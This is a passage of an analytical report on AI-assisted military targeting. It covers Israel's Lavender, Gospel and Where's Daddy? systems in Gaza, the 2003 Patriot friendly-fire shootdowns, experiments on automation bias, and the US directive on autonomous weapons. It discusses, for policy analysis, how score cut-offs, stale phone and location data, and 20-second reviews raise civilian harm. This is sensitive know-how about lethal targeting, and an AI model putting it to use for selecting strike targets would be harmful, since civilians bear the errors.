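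### Buildings, people and homes

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings to attack. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, describes it as generating targets almost automatically. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes a more modest program that gathers reports mentioning the same place, such as satellite images, phone data and informants' tips, and suggests that an analyst interested in a certain man might also be interested in that place. In Gaza, the place would probably be the man's family home.

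Lavender scores people as suspected militants. Where's Daddy? tracks the people Lavender has marked and signals when they enter their family homes. Human Rights Watch (2024) also examined a fourth tool, which used mobile phone tracking to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza.

The boundaries between the systems are not entirely clear. According to The Jerusalem Post, three people familiar with them told the Washington Post that estimates from various programs fed into the Gospel, which analysts could query. By any of these accounts, they are decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons.

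Israeli commanders wanted such tools because they had run out of targets in earlier wars. According to the London Review of Books, former chief of staff Aviv Kohavi boasted that the new tools could supply at least 100 targets a day, twice as many as intelligence units used to find in a year. The pressure for targets grew after 7 October. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. He was told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

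By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. That was more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014. If the new tools produced 100 targets a day, the minimum Kohavi gave, they would have supplied only 3,500 of the 15,000. Either the tools worked much faster than that or most of the targets came from other sources, and no published figures show which.

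### Scoring people from known examples

Lavender scores everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong, or be close, to an armed group such as Hamas's military wing. Legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak explain this in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their study of Lavender.

Rehak calls the technique positive-unlabeled learning. Developers start with a small number of people whom intelligence staff have confirmed as militants, the "positive" examples. Everyone else is "unlabeled", because the rest of the population includes both civilians and unidentified militants. The program looks for features that are more common among the confirmed militants than among everyone else. In a simple version, it gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights for each person. A high score means that someone's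 data resemble those of known militants, which is not direct evidence that the person has ever fought.

According to the Washington Post's sources, a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. Appearing in Hamas files is fairly strong evidence. The other signs are weaker, and the war probably made changes of address weaker still, because about 1.7 million people in Gaza had fled their homes by late November 2023, according to a UN count cited by +972 Magazine. If nobody adjusted the weights, the model would have become outdated as well as the records, and it would have raised the scores of ordinary families who had fled.

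Lavender's results also depend on which people its developers choose as confirmed examples of militants. Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, the investigation that revealed the system, reports that the developers counted some civil defence workers as militants in the training data. A program trained on such examples will look for more people like them.

Somebody must then choose a cut-off, the score above which the system marks a person as a suspected militant. The numbers in this example are invented. Imagine a town of 100,000 adults, 2,000 of whom are militants:

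| Cut-off | Militants marked | Civilians marked | Total marked | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 900 | 45 | 945 | 5% |
| 80 | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 | 10% |
| 60 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 40% |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 60 doubles the list. It adds 450 militants and 1,050 civilians, so 70% of the people added are civilians. At a cut-off of 80, civilians make up 10% of the whole list but about 19% of the 555 people who scored between 80 and 90. A reviewer with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the people just above the cut-off.

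Sylvia (2025) likewise argues that in real campaigns, a high threshold reduces deaths from mistaken identity if the systems are otherwise good, while a low one could make a campaign "effectively indiscriminate". One of Abraham's sources said the number of people on the list kept changing because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Under a broad definition, the system began to bring up police officers and civil defence workers.

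### What the 2024 claims imply

Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served during the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said the army knew that about 10% of these marks were errors. If both figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

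The 10% error rate reportedly comes from a manual check of several hundred names about two weeks into the war, after which the army gave officers sweeping approval to use the list. If the check found 10% errors in a random sample of 300 people, the true rate could plausibly be about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people out of 37,000. The check also covered the list at only one cut-off. If the army later lowered the cut-off, the error rate would have risen.

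This figure counts people marked, whether or not they were killed. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 Israel attacked. The figure also includes only mistakes about identity, so it excludes a correctly identified fighter's children who die in the strike.

One officer told Abraham about spending roughly 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. At that speed, reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish in two 12-hour shifts. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 9,250 hours, or about 39 days of 12-hour shifts for 20 analysts. An army in a hurry to find targets had a strong reason to prefer the shorter check. In a 2021 book, the officer who later commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described human approval as a "bottleneck".

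Checking that the target is male makes some sense, because the armed groups' fighters are men. The check would catch a case where a militant had given his phone to his wife, but it would miss most of the wrongly marked men, such as a brother to whom he had given the phone or a policeman whom the system had mistaken for a fighter.

The officers also described set limits on civilian deaths. Two of them said that in the first weeks the army would accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, where it had previously accepted none. For a senior commander it sometimes accepted more than 100. A source in the 2023 investigation also said the permitted number for a senior official had risen from dozens to hundreds.

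The army can't have reached these limits for everyone on the list. With 15 civilian deaths for each of 37,000 people, the total would have been 555,000, nearly eight times the roughly 72,000 deaths that Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded by February 2026. Either Israel never attacked most of the people on the list or a typical strike killed far fewer civilians than the reported limit, and both are probably true.

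### Data that ages within hours

Lavender and Where's Daddy? both depend heavily on phones. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked people who were using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. During the war, Gazans lost phones, replaced them and lent them to relatives, so a correct link between a number and a name could become wrong within days.

One source told +972 Magazine in 2023 that the Israeli army sometimes bombed based on the wide area where a phone had been detected, because narrowing down the location would have taken more time. Human Rights Watch warned more generally that the army's targeting tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

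A precise location soon goes out of date. According to Abraham, officers sometimes bombed a house at night when the target was not inside, because nobody had checked in real time whether he was there. A man could come home in the evening, trigger the alert and then go to sleep somewhere else. The bomb might hit the house hours later, when his family was still inside.

Location alerts go out of date as databases do, but over hours instead of years. If, for illustration, one in ten of the tracked men still at home left each hour and did not return, 73% would still be there after three hours and 53% after six. If the system had also misidentified 10% of the men, a strike three hours after the alert would find a real militant at home about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.73). In the other 34% of strikes, everyone in the house would be a civilian or at least not the intended target.

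If the army waits for a fighter to go home but strikes after he has left again, it is likely to hit his family. A late strike on a weapons store he has left may instead hit an empty building. The officers said the army chose homes because people were easier to find there.

Information about the other people in the house also went out of date. One of Abraham's sources described a program that estimated the number of civilians in a house by taking the number of residents before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood's population that had left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house for ten people counted as holding five. Such a house might be empty, or it might hold the original ten and 15 displaced relatives. To save time, the source said, the army stopped checking the estimate by watching homes. This account conflicts with the claim of a source in the 2023 investigation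 that the army knew "exactly" how many civilians each home contained. The two officers may have worked at different times or on different kinds of target, but neither account necessarily describes every strike.

The remedy for these problems is not a better database but a check, just before releasing the weapon, that the phone is still in the house, the right person is using it and nobody else has arrived. This takes an analyst's time for every strike, and according to Abraham's sources the army was unwilling to spend that time on junior militants. They said it had also stopped checking after strikes on such people whether the target had been killed. Without these later checks, an army can't learn how often its information was too old. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

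### The military's account

When the Lavender investigation appeared, the IDF said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The IDF also said analysts must make "independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and its directives, The Conversation reported. In a longer explanation published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) presents Habsora and Lavender as aids to intelligence analysis that make military activity more precise.

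An intelligence official told the Washington Post that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from these systems. The IDF told the Post, in comments the NZ Herald reprinted, that the tools had "minimised collateral damage". That could be true of individual strikes even if total harm rose, because better information about one house doesn't limit how many houses an army attacks.

The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, opened at the Venice film festival. The title is a Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Intelligence officers in the film describe a system that drew on thousands of hacked phones. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports their claim that the phrase "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, was enough to trigger an airstrike. Abraham told Balmer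 that the expected number of civilian deaths could sometimes reach 500.

The IDF responded in detail to the film *NAZA* on 1 October (Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, lists all seven points). It said that it had never approved a strike in which it expected anything close to 500 civilian deaths, that AI had never independently selected targets, and that its directives had never automatically authorised putting a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. In response to the claim that it ignored the results of its strikes, the IDF said that its assessments had led it to review hundreds of incidents.

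Some of these denials are compatible with the officers' claims. A person still selects every target if an officer approves each name from Lavender after 20 seconds. A directive can also cap what a certain rank may approve at 20 expected deaths without making approval automatic. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians per strike. That is consistent with such a cap and supports the number Abraham had reported eight months earlier.

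The IDF says analysts had to carry out independent examinations, but Abraham's sources say that in the early weeks nobody required analysts to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the system had marked someone. Perhaps the written rule existed and units under pressure did not follow it.

### How far to trust the anonymous officers

The military's best argument is that the witnesses, as intelligence staff, saw only the early stages of planning, and that later stages could add precautions or lower the estimate of civilian deaths. It also complains that the film gives no specific targets, dates, places or casualty figures and cites no documents, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026). This is a fair objection to the claim about 500 deaths, which outsiders can't check against any particular strike.

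The objection is weaker against what the officers say about identifying people. The IDF itself says that authorised intelligence officers identify the targets, so such witnesses would know this stage best.

The film *NAZA* draws on interviews with 24 soldiers over three years, but its directors had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations, according to +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026). The film therefore can't serve as separate confirmation of the 2024 article. The soldiers insisted on anonymity because they feared retaliation, and the IDF initially responded that nobody could verify whether they had served.

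Other evidence supports some parts of the story better than others. Lavender's existence is no longer disputed, and the Washington Post's separate sources confirmed that it scores people. Abraham also cites a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that starts from known militants, ranks other people by their similarity to them and applies a cut-off. This is hard to reconcile with the IDF's 2024 denial that it uses AI to identify operatives. The figures of 37,000 people and a 10% error rate have no comparable support. The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing personal practice, so it can't be taken as the average for the whole army.

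The IDF could settle much of this by letting outsiders examine its systems and the records of its reviews, but Sylvia wrote in 2025 that it had not yet done so. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that this lack of access was a reason not to jump to conclusions. He added that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning.

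Leaked data from an Israeli military intelligence database listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* (2025). This was about one in six of the roughly 53,000 people killed in Gaza by then, which suggests that five in six were civilians. But the database would have missed fighters whom nobody identified by name.

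Israeli officials had given much lower ratios of civilian to militant deaths. AURDIP's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* quotes a military spokesman who put the ratio at two to one in December 2023, and Netanyahu, who put it at about one to one in 2024. For the spokesman's ratio to hold in May 2025, Israel would have had to kill almost as many unidentified fighters as identified ones, which is conceivable because many of the dead were buried under rubble. Netanyahu's ratio is hard to believe, because it would require about 17,600 unidentified fighters among the dead, twice the number Israel could name.

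The leaked figures can't show how often Lavender was wrong. They cover deaths from every kind of attack, including artillery and ground fighting, and they don't separate people the army mistook for militants from people who died beside a militant. If the reported limits on civilian deaths are correct, a perfectly accurate Lavender would still have led to strikes that killed many more civilians than fighters.

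### Scores and the law of war

Woodcock and Rehak conclude that Israel's use of Lavender led to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. One difficulty is that, according to Woodcock, Lavender's score reflects membership of an armed group or closeness to one. A fighter is a lawful target, but a cousin, landlord or former classmate does not become one by talking to the fighter often on the phone. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt about their status.

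Supporters of these tools can argue that every method of identifying fighters in a crowded city makes errors, and that nobody knows whether analysts without software would have been more than 90% accurate. The law doesn't require certainty. Opinio Juris describes the tools as a potentially useful starting point if the IDF had enough analysts to investigate each of the 37,000 people and each recommended location.

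The legal question about the duty to verify in article 57 is mostly whether more checking was feasible. The army could surely have spent more than 20 seconds checking a target who was a junior militant asleep at home and posed no immediate threat. It might lose the chance to strike if he left, but it could wait for another.

Proportionality depends on the particular attack. An army can sensibly use a fixed number to decide which officers may approve a strike and which cases must go to a general. But a fixed number can't show that 15 expected civilian deaths are acceptable for any man above the cut-off, because the military advantage of killing a battalion commander differs greatly from that of killing a new recruit. Ben Daniel adds that the law applies to attacks one at a time, so thousands of strikes could each receive legal approval while nobody assesses the total harm.

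## The Patriot shootdowns and experiments on human review

The Israeli army and US Central Command both answer critics of their software by saying that a person approves each strike. Outsiders can seldom tell how well these reviewers catch the software's mistakes, because armed forces rarely publish how staff reviewed a particular target. Two exceptions come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Both governments later published findings about what had gone wrong.

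A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, a symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them.

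The computer identified such missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew then checked the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which should answer a coded radio signal automatically. It didn't answer, probably because its power supply had failed without setting off a warning in the cockpit. The computer had already used the lack of an answer in classifying the object, so the crew was partly counting the same evidence twice when it took this as a second sign that the object was hostile.

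They had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see wider air traffic. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF check that all coalition aircraft used.

The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The inquiry board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

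### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before each shot, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed on 2 April. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot for decades and helped lead the Army's study of the shootdowns.

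According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either didn't know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor searched for a target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 of Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to an aircraft carrier.

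The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that US Central Command gave a different account, in which two batteries and a command centre each mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

The two versions differ on whether anyone meant to fire. According to Hawley, the officer set off the launch by operating the control that was supposed to prevent it. In Central Command's version, the operators treated agreement between two batteries as confirmation, although two units with the same kind of radar and software can easily make the same mistake. Hawley's version explains how a jet could be mistaken for a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary does not.

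### Why the crews trusted the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

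With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very low error rate can be deadly. Two wrong shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but US Patriot units fired on only 11 targets in the whole campaign, so the two aircraft made up 18% of them. The other nine were ballistic missiles. The only target the Patriots engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, which was misidentified, so the system's good record against ballistic missiles was no reason to trust it on this other kind of threat.

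The board identified three shortfalls. The IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The different air-defence systems didn't share what they detected. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision. Hawley had warned the Army about this in 1992. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced training and staffed Patriot with less experienced crews. In 2004 the general in charge of air defence described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of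 boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley concludes that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules on human control. The Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each shot (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It also taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. The problem extends beyond Patriot. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18, Navy investigators found that rushed training and failed equipment had contributed.

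### Experiments with volunteers

Two accidents can't show how often people accept a machine's mistakes. Psychologists have tried to measure this by giving volunteers advice that is sometimes wrong.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments framed as drone warfare, one with 135 participants from a university and one with 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants could study it for as long as they liked before saying which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could make mistakes, but nobody told participants that it agreed or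 disagreed at random.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants would have done much better by ignoring the robot. A human appearance mattered little, since participants still reversed their answers 65% of the time when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. They were more likely to keep an answer if they had been confident in it, and somewhat more likely if it had been right.

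Changing an answer could be reasonable, given what the participants believed. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time and thinks the machine is right 80% of the time. The person would be right and the machine wrong in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of all rounds, and the reverse in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. When they disagree, the person's answer would then have a 37% chance of being correct (14 ÷ 38), so switching makes sense. If the machine is only guessing, the person's answer still has a 70% chance of being correct when they disagree, and switching is a mistake. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their main error was misjudging its reliability, and they received no feedback that could have corrected it.

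Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task was also far from military practice. The symbol had disappeared by the time the robot spoke, so participants could check what the robot said only against their memory.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to the Patriot crews' job. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most test rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested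 or still in testing.

Participants changed 23% of their answers after advice, but that figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. If they almost never switched in those rounds, they switched in nearly half of the others, which is closer to Holbrook and colleagues' results. They switched more often when the task was harder and less often if they had done well during practice.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after its advice. This rose to 25% for those with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while those who know more understand its limits. However, they counted switches to right and wrong answers alike, so a lower rate doesn't prove better judgment. The volunteers also had good reason to take advice, because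 they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five when practicing, and guessing would give 2.5.

### Experiments with cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It describes the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

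When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets had about an 8% chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18% for the civilians. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, while civilians paid little attention to this. In the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, though relying on such a description is sensible if it is accurate.

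Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study can't establish that. The two surveys were three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time. West Point also selects its students, and they got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of being better at the task.

The opposite error is to reject good advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's computer had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew overrode it under stress. (Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) includes the same disaster among accidents to which poor software development contributed, so the crew may not bear all the blame.)

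Cadets and civilians seemed equally prone to this error, failing to follow correct advice in 44% and 45% of rounds. These figures probably exaggerate their distrust, because the number of rounds in the calculation roughly matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, many people counted as rejecting correct advice had already given the correct answer themselves.

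Another recent experiment suggests that people defer to human advisers as readily as to robots. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an assistant in a command simulation, 41 with a robot and 21 with a person. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the assistant then recommended the opposite, 28 of these 30 changed their choice again.

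This dilemma had no correct answer, so the experiment measured how much the advice influenced people, not whether they made mistakes. It suggests that replacing the software with a human adviser wouldn't by itself make a commander more independent. But one program, unlike a single staff officer, can give the same bad advice in every headquarters at once.

### Too little time, too much trust, no independent information

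The accidents and experiments involve different kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

A reviewer may have good information but too little time to use it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, and an Israeli officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. Simply waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the radar would have kept collecting data and the aircraft's path would have stopped looking like a missile's, but a target record doesn't improve while a reviewer waits.

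The easier aircraft rounds best test whether people trust the AI too much, because participants had seen enough of the aircraft to identify it and had a guide to compare it with. The civilians who switched to a wrong answer had deferred to the AI on something they could have checked themselves. Training and better screens may help prevent this.

Sometimes, though, a reviewer cannot check the advice. In the harder aircraft rounds, one identifying feature was completely hidden, so Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out of their measure of automation bias. Their encouraging result for cadets therefore applies only where a reviewer can see the relevant evidence.

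Stale data create the same difficulty, even for an analyst who has a whole afternoon to review one building and no particular faith in software. The record might describe a naval headquarters. The coordinates match the building, the function code matches the description, and the reports behind it are genuine, because all of it was true when it was recorded. If the building had since become a school, the file would be exactly the same, so the analyst's approval adds no evidence that the navy is still there.

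In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 target records are outdated. If careful analysts read only the records and find them all consistent, they will approve all 1,000, and 2% of the approved targets will be wrong. If they also check recent pictures that reveal 16 of the 20 changes, they will approve 984 targets, of which four, about 0.4%, will be wrong.

Being more suspicious doesn't by itself lower the share of approved strikes that are wrong. If analysts rejected half the records without knowing which were outdated, they would approve about 500, including about 10 wrong ones. The number of wrong strikes would fall because there were fewer strikes overall, but the error rate would still be 2%.

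Real cases can combine these failures, as at Minab, where the reviewers reportedly had pictures that already showed signs of the school.

### What helps

The strongest logical case is for giving reviewers independent information, though none of these experiments gave a separate source to only some reviewers. The British inquiry board thought a wider view of the air traffic would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs for reducing automation bias make users think critically and verify the output themselves. Just adding an explanation of the machine's answer can increase misplaced trust.

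The evidence for training is promising but limited. Apart from the West Point results, it comes mainly from the Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley's team tested a new kind of training on members of an operational Patriot unit. Instead of the usual rote drills, expert instructors led repeated practice designed to build judgment. Hawley reported positive results but gave no figures. Patriot units could later get extra training equipment, but the Army didn't reorganise its courses around the new method. It also kept moving operators to other jobs before they became proficient.

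Participants in both the drone and aircraft experiments decided before seeing the machine's answer, but many still changed their minds. Neither experiment included a group that saw the machine's answer first, so deciding first may still have reduced the errors. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite a study by Buçinca and others in which measures that forced people to think analytically reduced overtrust in an AI that helped them plan healthy meals.

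An analyst who has used a program for a long time may still be influenced by it even when deciding before seeing its answer. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away.

### From volunteers to targeting staffs

Unlike the volunteers, military staffs know the work, review targets in teams, and may have days instead of seconds to assess a fixed site. They also know that a mistake could kill people. The 58% and 67% figures from the drone experiments are therefore poor estimates of how often an intelligence analyst would defer to a machine.

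Other differences make the real job harder. The volunteers had no commander pressing them for more targets and did not work 12-hour shifts. About half of the advice they received was wrong, whereas a useful military system is right most of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has approved 200 good targets in a row may be less alert to the next one than a volunteer who expects some of the advice to be wrong.

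The aircraft experiments also tested only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and not errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Errors of omission matter most when a record is outdated and the software hasn't flagged it.

The Patriot crews were serving soldiers in a real war, so the shootdowns are better evidence that trained people can fail in this way than any online survey. But the crews had about a minute to decide and were protecting themselves and other troops from attack, so they are a poor model for staff preparing a list of buildings to strike.

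Armed forces could measure the problem directly by adding outdated records to an exercise without telling the reviewers. If half the reviewers also received a recent picture of each site, comparing the two groups would show how many errors came from missing information and how many from reviewers not looking.

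## The US rule on human judgment and the dispute with Anthropic

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US rule on human control of weapons, does not specify how long a reviewer must spend on a target or what evidence the reviewer must see. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An official quoted by the department called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change".

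### What the directive requires

The US directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing the chance to clear up this ambiguity. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the phrase had long been central to the US position in UN talks, so changing it would have been very significant.

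The phrase allows a commander to exercise judgment in advance by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon, so a person does not have to approve each attack. The weapon must keep to the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. The armed services must also test the weapon under realistic conditions, train its operators and have lawyers review it.

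There is a reasonable case for leaving the level of judgment open. A Patriot crew may have one minute to decide, while the planners of a strike on a warehouse may have months, and no single standard would suit both. But a vague standard is hard to enforce, because an officer who approved a target after 20 seconds could argue that this was an appropriate level of judgment.

The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Instead, three senior officials must approve certain weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before US forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The rules would apply to some typical weapons as follows:

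| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile fired at a building that planners chose | No | People selected the target |
| Supervised air-defence battery that automatically shoots down missiles attacking a staffed base | No | Exception for defence against objects |
| The same kind of battery, but designed to fire at people | Yes | The exception does not cover human targets |
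| Drone that searches for enemy radars and attacks them without approval | Yes | It selects its own targets |
| System that automatically jams enemy drones | No | Exception for non-lethal, non-physical force against objects |

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review altogether.

### Software that only recommends targets

The 2023 directive explicitly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) did not list this exclusion, though it also covered only weapons. Since the Maven Smart System doesn't fire anything, the simplest reading is that the directive doesn't apply to it.

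But the directive also defines a category of semi-autonomous weapon systems, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. This category includes systems that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" or "prioritizing selected targets", and Maven does both. The more closely the Pentagon connects Maven to the units that carry out strikes, the harder it is to argue that it is separate from their weapons.

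Even on this second reading, Maven would not need senior review, because a person still selects the targets. But the rules on testing, training and screen design would apply, as would a requirement that relevant staff be able to understand and audit the data sources. Maven's designers might then have to let officers see where a target record came from and how old its evidence was, though officers would not be required to check.

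Another provision comes closer to a check for stale data. Before US forces receive an autonomous weapon, the senior officials must confirm that somebody will monitor changes in its "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could make the weapon fail. Such monitoring might detect that a naval building has become a school. But this provision is part of the senior review, so it would not cover Maven or a Tomahawk missile.

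The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab were not autonomous weapons, because people had chosen the target. The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", in which force hits people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. This term may not fit Minab, since planners apparently meant to hit the building but did not know it was a school. The directive requires anyone who authorises the use of a weapon to follow the law of war, which includes the duty to verify targets, but it would not otherwise have required anyone to recheck the Minab record.

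### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. The directive was by then central to a debate in Washington about whether the US had adequate safeguards for AI-assisted bombing, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

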